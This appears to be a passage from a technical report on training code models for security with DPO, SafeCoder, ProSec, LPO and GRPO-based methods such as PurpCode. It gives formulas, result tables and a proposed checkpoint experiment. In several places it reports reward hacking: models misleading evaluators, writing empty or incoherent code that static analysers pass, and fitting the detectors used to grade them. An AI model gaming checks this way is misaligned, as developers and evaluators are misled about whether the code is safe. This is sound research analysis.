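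The other task, answering questions about a long story, had worse problems. The reward model never received the story, and the model in training received so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues corrected both problems, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. But they did not rerun the programming task or repeat any experiments with human evaluators, so their failed replication provides little direct evidence about code.

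A check by Wen and colleagues partly addresses the criticism. When they rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. If that run had the same token limits, the limits can't fully explain the original result, so the weak reward must have contributed. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They are more sceptical that it happens with feedback from paid annotators. Cursor trains on keypresses and retained edits, which are user feedback, the riskier kind.

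Wen and colleagues measured whether programs were correct, not whether they were vulnerable, and they used no human preference labels in the code model's reward, so their experiment does not directly show that preference tuning affects security. It does support the narrower claim that rewarding a model for passing a superficial check can increase the number of faults that people miss. Injection flaws are among the faults that superficial checks miss.

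### How general tuning could help, harm or do nothing

If general preference tuning improves security, the most plausible reason is that secure code tends to be good in other respects. Even the reward model that Paul and colleagues trained only on correctness usually scored the more secure program higher. Training a language model with such a reward model could also make its code more secure. In addition, annotators recognise some security flaws and give lower ratings to code that contains them.

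Even a slight tendency among judges could matter. Suppose the model writes secure code 60% of the time before tuning. Under the exact solution given by Rafailov and colleagues, raising the secure share to 65% takes a reward gap of β times the change in the log of the odds, or about 0.21β:

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.60/0.40}\right) \approx 0.21$$

That gap corresponds to judges who choose the secure program 55.3% of the time with β = 1, but only 50.5% with β = 0.1. If the same judges leaned just as slightly towards the *insecure* program, perhaps because it was shorter, the secure share would fall to about 55%. A company therefore can't assume that a nearly neutral judge will leave security unchanged.

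DPO can also cause harm when the judge made the right choice. Its loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even as both become less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* illustrates this with an example of three possible answers, adapted here to the login page. Suppose a model writes the secure parameterised query 30% of the time, a version that crashes 20% of the time, and the insecure joined query 50% of the time. The only training pair prefers the parameterised query to the version that crashes. The loss reaches its minimum once the crashing version disappears, even if the parameterised query falls to 20% and the joined query rises to 80%.

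In an experiment on three small code models, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers and shifted it to whatever output was already most likely. If pretraining has made an insecure pattern the most likely answer, DPO could reinforce it.

Training on text unrelated to code may also make generated code less secure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct on internet comments. The rate of vulnerabilities in the models' code rose by 16% in relative terms after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, though the code was at least as likely to work as before. Preference datasets contain a lot of ordinary conversation, so preference tuning could have a similar effect. But the study used fine-tuning by imitation rather than preference tuning, and its measurement is questionable.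 Wu and colleagues counted errors and warnings from Bandit and from Pylint, a general code-quality checker, on HumanEval puzzles that seldom involve security, so some of the "vulnerabilities" may have been ordinary coding faults.

Alternatively, general tuning may have almost no effect on security. Most safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a computer virus. A request for a login page is harmless, so the model should fulfil it, but learning when to refuse does not teach it how to write the page's database query securely. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that leading models still produced vulnerabilities more than 13% of the time when the prompt asked for secure code and included the static analyser's guidelines. It concludes that existing safety training does not adequately cover flaws in code written for harmless requests.

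Tuning might reduce the flaws that annotators recognise while increasing those that come with shorter code, leaving the average unchanged.

### The missing experiment

Researchers can properly test the effect of preference tuning on OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), because AI2 publishes a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each training stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested how twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints respond to harmful requests. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch that became the ordinary assistant, this rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after fine-tuning and ended at 9.8%. DPO also made the models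 less safe in the branch trained to reason.

Anyone comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have credited tuning as a whole with a large improvement and missed the step backwards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a similar example from OLMo 2. Errors on a recall test fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

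No one seems to have published this kind of comparison for code security on OLMo, AI2's related Tülu models or any other open model. PurpCode did measure security after each stage, but its training was aimed at security.

The main comparison should be between the checkpoints immediately before and after DPO, with the base and final models included for context. All of them should receive the same prompts, with no mention of security. Unfinished files would work better as prompts than chat messages, because a base model hasn't learned the chat format.

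Tests that attack the running program, as in CWEval, should be the main measure of security. Two static analysers would show whether the result depends on the detector. Security experts should also review a random sample of code from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint produced it, because tuning may change the kinds of flaw and therefore the share that the detectors catch. The main score should be the secure-and-correct rate. The study should also report the share of working programs that are vulnerable, because a training stage that only makes more programs work can raise the main score without making the working code safer.

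Comparing AI2's checkpoints would still not prove that the preferences caused a change, since the DPO stage also adds new prompts and more training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives the same caution about its own results. A control run could repeat the DPO stage with the preferred and rejected labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. If the model's security changes just as much in that run, the judges' preferences were not the cause. Another run without any coding pairs would show whether preferences about ordinary conversation affect code. Both runs are practical with public tools. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes rerunning OLMo 2's fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning stages using AI2's own scripts with almost no changes.

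How many programs would it take? Suppose the aim is to detect a rise in the secure-and-correct rate from 40% to 45%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. If every program came from a different task, the usual formula would give

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4875}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}529$$

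programs from each checkpoint. Giving both checkpoints the same tasks is more efficient, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. If each checkpoint writes *m* programs per task, the number of tasks needed is

$$T = \frac{7.84\,\big(s^2 + 2v/m\big)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *v* is the average variance between programs written for the same task, and *s* is the standard deviation of tuning's true effect across tasks. Suppose *v* is 0.12 and *s* is 15 percentage points. The experiment then needs about 820 tasks with one program per task, 146 with 10, and 109 with 20. CWEval's 119 tasks would be enough with 20 programs each, or 2,380 programs per checkpoint. Even with unlimited programs per task, the experiment would need 71 tasks.

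Under the same assumptions, the experiment by He and colleagues, with 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios, has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gains for Phi-2 (2.8 points) and Llama 2 (3.4 points) could therefore be due to chance, while the other four gains are probably real.

Testing three stages instead of one would take about a third more tasks to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. These figures also cover only a single training run. Two runs of DPO on the same data can produce different models, so researchers would need to repeat the stage with several random seeds to measure how much the secure-and-correct rate varies between runs.

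## Training on pairs of secure and insecure code

A company can use preference tuning to make generated code more secure by training on pairs of programs written for the same request, with the more secure program always the preferred answer. In the methods below, no human rater compares the two programs. Static analysers do most of the labelling, and language models often write the programs. The preference labels therefore include any mistakes the tools make.

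### SafeCoder: imitating the fix and avoiding the flaw

SafeCoder (He et al., 2024) predates most of this work. It uses supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, with an added penalty for writing known flaws.

The pairs come from real repairs. He and colleagues started with more than 145 million GitHub commits and searched the commit messages for words that suggest a security fix. They discarded large changes, which usually do something else as well. About 150,000 commits remained, of which CodeQL could analyse about 25,000. In 1,211 cases it found a flaw before the change and none afterwards. After rebalancing and cleaning, the researchers had 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs and six programming languages. GPT-4 wrote a request for each pair that did not mention security. Adding an earlier hand-checked collection brought the total to 1,268 pairs.

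In one pair, the request is for a function that generates an RSA key, which is used for encryption. The insecure version asks for a key of 1,024 bits and the secure version for 2,048, the recommended minimum. Everything else is identical. SafeCoder compares the two programs token by token and builds a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each token that differs and a 0 for each token that doesn't. It then trains on two losses:

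$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m^w_t \log P(y_{w,t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^l_t \log\big(1 - P(y_{l,t})\big)$$

Here *y_w* is the secure program, *y_l* is the insecure one, and *m^w* and *m^l* are their masks. *P* is the probability that the model gives token *t* after reading the request and the preceding tokens. The first loss rewards the secure tokens, and the second, called an unlikelihood loss, penalises the insecure ones. If the model gives "2048" a probability of 0.3 and "1024" a probability of 0.6, the losses are 1.20 and 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the losses fall to 0.22 and 0.11.

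These losses push each probability in a fixed direction, whereas DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers compare. The first loss rises whenever the secure tokens become less likely.

SafeCoder mixes the security pairs with a much larger set of ordinary examples in a single training run. The SafeCoder paper compares this with the same training without the security pairs, which is a good control. Across six small models, 59 to 70% of the generated code was secure without the pairs and 89 to 93% was secure with SafeCoder. The share of HumanEval problems solved fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

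Removing the mask lowered the secure rate from 92% to 80% for StarCoder 1B and from 91% to 80% for Phi-2. Removing the penalty for insecure tokens lowered it by 5 and 12 points, respectively.

Imitating real fixes without either technique has produced smaller gains. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) trained two models on the repaired code from 4,900 vulnerability fixes in C and C++. The share of the models' output that was secure rose by about 6 percentage points in C and 5 in C++. Training on functions or blocks of code worked better than training on whole files, which are mostly unrelated to the fix, or on isolated lines, which lack context.

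### ProSec: pairs from the model's own mistakes

Real fixes are scarce, and they may not resemble the mistakes that a particular model makes. He and colleagues also note that SafeCoder doesn't cover models that have already been through instruction tuning. ProSec, the method of Xu and colleagues mentioned at the start of this report, addresses both problems by generating its own pairs:

1. A language model takes a CWE entry and writes coding requests that are likely to provoke that weakness. For SQL injection, it might ask for a page that lets staff search customers by any field they like.
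2. The model in training answers the requests, and a static analyser picks out the answers with flaws.
3. A language model repairs the flawed programs, and the analyser checks the repairs.
4. Each repaired program becomes the preferred answer, and the flawed original becomes the rejected one.
5. The researchers add pairs in which the model's normal code is the preferred answer, choosing cases that security training would be likely to damage.

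The fifth step is there because a model trained only on security pairs may learn to add security measures even where they get in the way, such as using Argon2 to hash a cache key.

Xu and colleagues then train on the pairs with a preference loss. They also tried DPO and other losses, but their main choice was SimPO, which works like DPO without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma)\big], \qquad \Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

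|*y*| is the length of a program in tokens, so SimPO compares the average log-probability per token. The margin γ tells the model how far ahead the preferred program should be.

According to Xu and colleagues, ProSec's requests produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as an ordinary instruction dataset, and the resulting set of pairs was seven times as large as its predecessor's. They tested small models, including Phi-3 mini and CodeLlama 7B, on tasks from CyberSecEval. They report that ProSec's models were 25 to 35% more secure than models trained with the earlier approach, and just as good at general programming.

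### Six changed tokens in a function of 200

SimPO and DPO score whole programs, although a security fix may change only a few tokens. For example, the secure and insecure versions of a 200-token function may differ only in tokens 81 to 86.

Under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the six tokens supply 3% of the terms in the loss. The other 97% train the model to reproduce code that both versions share.

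In a preference loss, the first 80 tokens cancel out, because the model predicts the same tokens from the same context in both programs. Tokens 87 to 200 are also the same in both programs, but they don't cancel, because the context before them differs.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of each of the six secure tokens by 0.5, making each about 65% more likely. The total for the secure program rises by 3, and its average per token rises by 0.015. Making each of the 114 later tokens in the secure program 2.7% more likely would produce the same increases. SimPO rewards both changes equally, but the second doesn't make the model more likely to write the secure lines. In practice, training does some of each, and raising the probability of the later tokens does little to make the code more secure.

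Real pairs usually differ in more than six tokens out of 200. In SafeCoder's data, they differ on average in about 9% of a program's tokens, which would be 18 out of 200.

### Localized preference optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which applies SafeCoder's mask to a preference loss. The paper also introduces DiSCo, a dataset of Python pairs.

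GPT-4o wrote both programs in every pair. The researchers collected 534 descriptions of security problems from MITRE's CWE pages and the manuals of CodeQL and Bandit, and listed 75 Python libraries that are often involved in such problems. They combined the two lists into 10,000 prompts. In each prompt, they asked GPT-4o for a program with a given flaw, a version with the flaw fixed by the smallest possible change, an explanation of each, and a short request that either program would satisfy.

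CodeQL and Bandit still found problems in 37.4% of the "secure" programs. The researchers showed GPT-4o the warnings and asked for another attempt, which reduced the figure to 12.7%. Three rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the programs became over-engineered, so the researchers used only one. The finished dataset has 9,987 examples covering 431 CWEs.

The two versions in a pair can differ in more than security. In one published example, the request is for a function that downloads data from a web address. The insecure version uses an outdated encryption protocol and doesn't verify the server's identity. The secure version corrects both but also adds a time limit and error handling, so the mask covers error handling too. The insecure version would also crash, because it passes the download function a setting that the function doesn't accept. A static analyser would probably miss this.

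Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write a short security explanation, *R*, followed by the secure program. *R* names the likely weakness, describes it, and says what the insecure and secure versions do. The second stage applies the masked loss. If *z_w* is the explanation followed by the secure program, and *z_l* is the same explanation followed by the insecure one, the masked gap is

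$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m^w_t \log\pi_\theta(z_{w,t}\mid x, z_{w,<t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m^l_t \log\pi_\theta(z_{l,t}\mid x, z_{l,<t})$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) \;+\; \alpha\sum_t (1-m^w_t)\log\pi_\theta(z_{w,t}\mid x, z_{w,<t})\Big]$$

The masks are 0 throughout *R* and wherever the two programs match. The second term, weighted by α, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the tokens the first term ignores. It keeps the model writing normal code around the fix.

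In the 200-token function, the mask removes the 114 later tokens from the comparison. The six remaining tokens keep the same weight, because LPO still divides by the full length of the program. With the paper's setting of β = 10, that weight is 10/200, or 0.05, per token.

When a fix is very small, the loss therefore keeps changing the model's probabilities long after the model has learned the fix. The margin γ is 5.4. Even if the model were already certain of the six secure tokens, it would reach that margin only when each insecure token had a log-probability of −18, or a probability of about one in 66 million. For a typical DiSCo pair, where about 16% of the insecure tokens and 26% of the secure ones differ, a probability of about 3% for each insecure token would be enough.

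### How much LPO reduced security warnings

The researchers tested four models on four sets of security-sensitive Python tasks and counted a program as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit found any problem in it. These are the percentages of insecure programs on one of the sets, SecurityEval:

| Model | Original | SFT on DiSCo | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 20.9 |
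| CodeLlama 7B | 55.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 11.4 |
| Average (calculated) | 55.6 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 15.7 |

The paper's main result is a 19 to 40% reduction in security issues. These figures match the average reductions in percentage points on the four task sets, which range from about 20 on DiSCo's own test tasks to 40 on SecurityEval. Individual reductions range from 14 to 53 points. LPO gave the lowest rate of security issues in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. The exception was Phi-2 on a set of 29 prompts, where LPO did worse than plain SFT.

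Nearly two-thirds of the improvement on SecurityEval came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference loss was applied. LPO then halved the amount of insecure code that remained, while DPO and SimPO, trained on the same pairs, hardly changed it.

This pattern follows from the dilution argument. In a test on StarCoder2, removing the mask raised the share of insecure code from 11.4% to 32.0%, which supports the argument. But DPO and SimPO barely changed the models, and learning rates that were too low could also explain that.

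### Whether a preference loss adds anything to imitation

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* reached a more sceptical conclusion about DPO. Its researchers took correct solutions to APPS puzzles and used ProSec's techniques to inject vulnerabilities into them, which gave 3,145 pairs. (Despite the title, nobody asked people which of these programs they preferred.) They trained six small models and measured secure rates on CyberSecEval:

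| Model | Original | DPO | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning raised the secure rate by 14 points, while DPO alone raised it by less than 2. Running DPO after fine-tuning added 0.2 points, with three models improving slightly and three getting slightly worse. A combined loss that shifts gradually from imitation to DPO averaged 87%, about the same as fine-tuning with or without DPO afterward.

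DPO seemed to help with only one type of flaw, weak hash functions. Across all six models combined, the share of secure code on those tasks rose from 91% after fine-tuning to 94% after DPO, and five of the six models improved. On hard-coded passwords, the share fell from 88% to 87%.

The researchers argue that the model should simply imitate the best answer when a computer can verify it, as they assume is the case for security. DPO is more useful for qualities such as speed, where the model may be able to find a better answer than the example.

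In both papers, ordinary DPO added almost nothing after supervised fine-tuning. Their results differ on whether supervised fine-tuning alone is enough. On DiSCo, it still left 30% of programs with a warning, and LPO halved that share with no new data. StarCoder2 also reached 12.1% with LPO when the researchers skipped the first-stage fine-tuning, so a preference loss can produce nearly all of the improvement if it concentrates on the right tokens.

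ProSec is harder to reconcile with these results, because it reported large gains from SimPO without a mask. The origin of the pairs probably explains part of the difference:

| Method | Source of the pairs | Who or what labels them | Security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | Programmers' fixes on GitHub | CodeQL | CodeQL |
| ProSec | The model's own flawed code, repaired | Static analyser | CyberSecEval |
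| LPO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, CodeQL and Bandit | CodeQL and Bandit |
| *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* | Puzzle solutions with injected flaws | The injection procedure | CyberSecEval |

ProSec uses programs that the model wrote as the rejected examples. If a model writes the joined query half the time, training against it can shift a lot of probability to other programs. Eliminating an injected flaw that the model would have written once in a thousand attempts changes almost nothing. DPO can reduce its loss on a pair with such a flaw by making an unlikely program even less likely.

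The baselines differ too. ProSec's headline figure of 25 to 35% is relative to an earlier security method, not to SFT on its own repaired programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference loss. The 14-point gain from SFT on puzzle solutions lacks a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same puzzles without the security pairs. Puzzle solutions are short and rarely use files, databases or the operating system's shell, so a model that picked up their style might trigger fewer of CyberSecEval's rules without having learned anything about security.

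It isn't even clear that the insecure half of a pair is necessary. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, had GPT-4o and Claude write training programs from MITRE's CWE entries. One version of their dataset has 856 pairs of flawed and repaired programs, which they used with SafeCoder's method. Another contains only secure programs, for ordinary fine-tuning. With about the same number of examples, the two gave nearly equal secure rates:

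| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeGen2 7B | Mistral 7B | StarCoder 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 64.4% | 49.0% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Secure programs only | 61.9% | 49.1% | 62.0% | 66.2% |

This seems to contradict He and colleagues, whose models lost 5 to 12 points without the penalty for insecure tokens. The comparisons aren't equivalent, since Li and colleagues changed the examples as well as the loss. Secure programs are also easier to produce in bulk than pairs, because nobody has to generate a convincing flaw first. All four models did better when trained on 15,600 secure programs than when trained on pairs.

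### Learning to satisfy the analyser

The LPO experiments used CodeQL and Bandit both to help create the training data and to evaluate the results, and this overlap may have affected the scores. When the researchers trained StarCoder2 on GPT-4o's first attempts, without corrections based on the analysers' warnings, 30.7% of StarCoder2's programs were insecure. With the corrections, 11.4% were.

More than a third of the uncorrected "secure" examples had a warning, so better examples may simply have produced a better model. Or the model may have learned which patterns CodeQL and Bandit flag, including harmless ones. Results from the same two tools can't distinguish between these explanations. The large advantage of LPO over SFT is uncertain for the same reason. Running an attack test such as CWEval on the same models would help to show which explanation is right.

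He and colleagues used CodeQL to check programs from SafeCoder models for one expected flaw per task and found about 90% of them secure. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* counted any warning from CodeQL or Bandit, and about half of the SafeCoder models' programs on SecurityEval had at least one, a slightly better result than the original models had. On two of the other task sets, three of the four SafeCoder models did worse than the originals.

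Li and colleagues tested two SafeCoder models with both an analyser and attacks:

| | CodeLlama 7B, CodeQL secure rate | CodeLlama 7B, CWEval secure and correct | Mistral 7B, CodeQL secure rate | Mistral 7B, CWEval secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.6% | 8.9% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 60.4% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct (secure programs only) | 69.8% | 22.9% | 66.4% | 18.3% |

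SafeCoder improved both models according to CodeQL but made both slightly worse on CWEval, which also requires programs to work. Secure-Instruct improved them on both measures, although its training data had been filtered with CodeQL and another analyser, SonarQube. Training on programs that pass analysers' checks can therefore produce gains that hold up under attack, but it doesn't always. CodeGen2's secure rate rose by 8 points under CodeQL, while its CWEval score stayed at about 7%.

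Li and colleagues also read 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and judged them all secure. This is hard to reconcile with the manual check by Dai and colleagues, in which CodeQL missed 19 of 21 vulnerable programs. The reviewers may have applied different standards, for example by looking only for the flaw that a task was designed to provoke.

### Flaws missing from the training data

A model trained on the repaired login query should write more secure login queries. The training would be much more useful if it also reduced kinds of flaws that the training pairs don't cover.

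SafeCoder mostly failed this test. He and colleagues tried it on tasks built around CWEs that were missing from its training data:

| Model | Ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder | Change in points (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |

Only Mistral gained much. The others had improved by more than 20 points on familiar CWEs.

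LPO did far better on a similar test. The researchers removed from DiSCo every example of a CWE that appears in SecurityEval or in LLMSecEval, another of the task sets, and trained StarCoder2 on the rest. The model kept almost nine-tenths of the improvement it got from training on all of DiSCo. On SecurityEval, 16.6% of its programs were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.3% before LPO. On LLMSecEval, the figures were 18.5%, 12.6% and 65.8%.

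That may overstate how well the training transfers, because CWE categories overlap. Besides CWE-89, the catalogue has a separate entry for SQL injection through one library (CWE-564) and a broader one for unsafe database queries of any kind (CWE-943). Removing the examples labelled CWE-89 could therefore leave others that cover the same flaw. The researchers themselves attribute the result to DiSCo's wide coverage and the overlap between CWEs. A stricter test would remove whole families of related flaws, or every example involving databases.

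On StarCoder2, LPO eliminated warnings in 8 of the 32 CWE categories found in the original model's code. SafeCoder eliminated them in one, SQL injection, where LPO's code still had warnings.

### What happened to working code

Models can satisfy LPO's masked loss by writing incoherent code, because an analyser can't find a flaw in code that makes no sense. The researchers saw models drift towards such programs, which they describe as reward hacking. The second term in the loss is meant to prevent this drift, which a security score alone would not reveal. When the researchers removed the term from StarCoder2's training, the share of insecure code on SecurityEval fell further, from 11.4% to 8.0%. But the model also solved fewer problems on HumanEvalX, a version of HumanEval, dropping from 38.9% to 27.4%.

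With the full loss, general coding ability held up fairly well. These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEvalX and on MBXP, a set of simpler tasks:

| Model | HumanEvalX: original | SFT | LPO | MBXP: original | SFT | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.4 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 44.3 | 40.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4 | 37.1 | 28.7 | 32.5 | 45.5 | 42.1 |
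| StarCoder2 7B | 33.2 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 44.9 |

Every LPO model outperformed its original model, but the improvement came from the supervised stage, and the preference stage reversed some of it. All four models did worse on MBXP after LPO than after SFT, and Mistral lost most of its gain on HumanEvalX. When the researchers read the failures, they found that some programs had become needlessly complicated, with extra error handling and roundabout replacements for simple functions.

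The security and coding scores also come from different prompts. The prompt for the security tasks ended with a heading directing the model to write its security explanation before the code, while the prompt for HumanEvalX and MBXP had the model write the code directly. A developer would have to choose one of these formats, and the paper doesn't report how well the models code when they write the explanation first.

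The paper also compares StarCoder2 after LPO with much larger models that were told to keep security in mind. On SecurityEval, 11.4% of StarCoder2's programs had a warning, compared with 46.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53.2% for GPT-4o. But StarCoder2 solved only 38.9% of the HumanEvalX problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92.3% and GPT-4o solved 87.7%. Nobody tested whether the SecurityEval programs worked, so some of StarCoder2's programs without warnings may be unusable. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* doesn't show whether its security-tuned models write working code either, because it reports only their secure rates.

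## Reinforcement learning with a security reward

The training pairs in the previous section were fixed before training began. In online reinforcement learning, a detector instead scores programs the model writes during training, so the feedback applies to the model's current mistakes. Over thousands of scored programs, the model can also learn to write insecure code that the detector misses.

### Four programs for one prompt

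Most of this work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several programs for the same prompt, and the detector or another judge gives each one a reward. GRPO then measures how far each reward *r_i* lies above or below the average of its group of *n*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

*A_i* is called the advantage, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The update is broadly the same policy gradient that Cursor uses for Tab, with *A_i* in place of the raw reward. It makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

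Suppose the prompt asks for the login function, and the model writes two versions of the joined query, one parameterised query, and a function with a name but no code inside it. The table gives the advantages under two rewards:

| Program | Reward for security alone | Advantage | Reward for secure code that works | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined query | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Joined query, reworded | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
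| Parameterised query | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Empty function | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the reward depends only on security, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and training reinforces the empty function as strongly as the parameterised query. If the program must also work to earn the reward, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. Training then discourages the empty function as much as the joined queries, and reinforces the parameterised query more strongly than before.

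The model learns nothing from a group in which every program earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. This happens when the model always or never writes the joined query.

### Rules first, then rewards

*PurpCode* applies a two-stage method to general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the first stage, rule learning, the researchers give the model a coding request, safety rules and hints about the relevant CWEs. For a request to load a YAML file, a hint might recommend `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning, and the researchers keep one that passes their checks. They then fine-tune the model on the kept answers with only a short reminder of the rules, so that it learns to recall the details itself.

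The second stage, GRPO, uses about 78,000 prompts designed to provoke vulnerable code, 46,000 ordinary programming problems with tests, 11,000 security questions and 8,000 malicious requests. CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, checks the responses to the security prompts. The researchers also tried GRPO without rule learning, but the untrained model could not reason about security well enough for the rewards to be effective.

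Early in the project, the model learned to get the reward by writing no code, which always counted as secure. The researchers then changed the reward so that only answers that contain code and pass CodeGuru get the full 1. Refusals get 0.8, because some requests should be refused, and vulnerable code gets 0.

This fix leaves two gaps. First, the empty login function contains code, so it would still earn the full reward on a security prompt, where no tests run. Only the separate programming problems teach the model that code has to work. Second, a reward of 0.8 is high for a refusal. If a group consists of one secure program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs, the refusal's advantage is +0.77, so training makes it more likely even when the request was harmless. This reverses only when the model usually succeeds. With three secure programs and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is −1.73.

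The finished models did not refuse too many harmless requests. One of the tests in *PurpCode* has 750 harmless requests that resemble requests for attack tools. The 32B model answered 84% of them before training, 63% after rule learning and 93% after reinforcement learning. The security questions probably helped, because the model got no reward for refusing to answer them.

These are the security results, in per cent, after each stage:

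| Test and detector | 14B: start | Rules | GRPO | 32B: start | Rules | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (CodeGuru) | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval, Python only (attack tests) | 48 | 52 | 52 | 40 | 40 | 48 |

CodeGuru supplied both the reward and the CyberSecEval scores. The large gain on CodeLMSec is better evidence because it was measured with CodeQL, which was not used in the reward, but CodeLMSec doesn't test whether the code works. CWEval does, and the gains on it are small. Every CWEval score in the table is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 tasks with one answer each. That would mean the 32B model solved two more tasks than before and the 14B model one more.

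No stage of PurpCode scored below its starting model on CWEval. SafeCoder, which the researchers applied to the same 14B model for comparison, lowered the model's CWEval score from 48% to 20%, or from twelve tasks to five, while raising its CodeLMSec score to 97.9%. A model can evidently come close to a perfect score on CodeLMSec while writing very little usable code. The SafeCoder model also answered only 26% of the 750 harmless requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because SafeCoder's developers designed it for base models.

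One variant of PurpCode, a 14B model trained with an older sampler called DAPO, scored 48% on CWEval after reinforcement learning, down from 52% after rule learning. Both DAPO and PurpCode's own sampler are meant to give each update a fixed number of useful groups, meaning groups with differing rewards. DAPO keeps drawing prompts until it has enough and discards the surplus, which was 15% of the useful prompts. PurpCode's sampler sets the number of prompts using the share of useful groups in the previous batch. If an update needs 100 useful groups and 80% of the last batch were useful, it draws 125 prompts. The drop in score amounts to one task, which is too little to conclude that either sampler produces safer code.

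### A trained detector as the reward model

Static analysers are slow, cover a limited set of flaws and often need code that compiles. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the analyser with a language model in SecCoderX, the system they present in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*.

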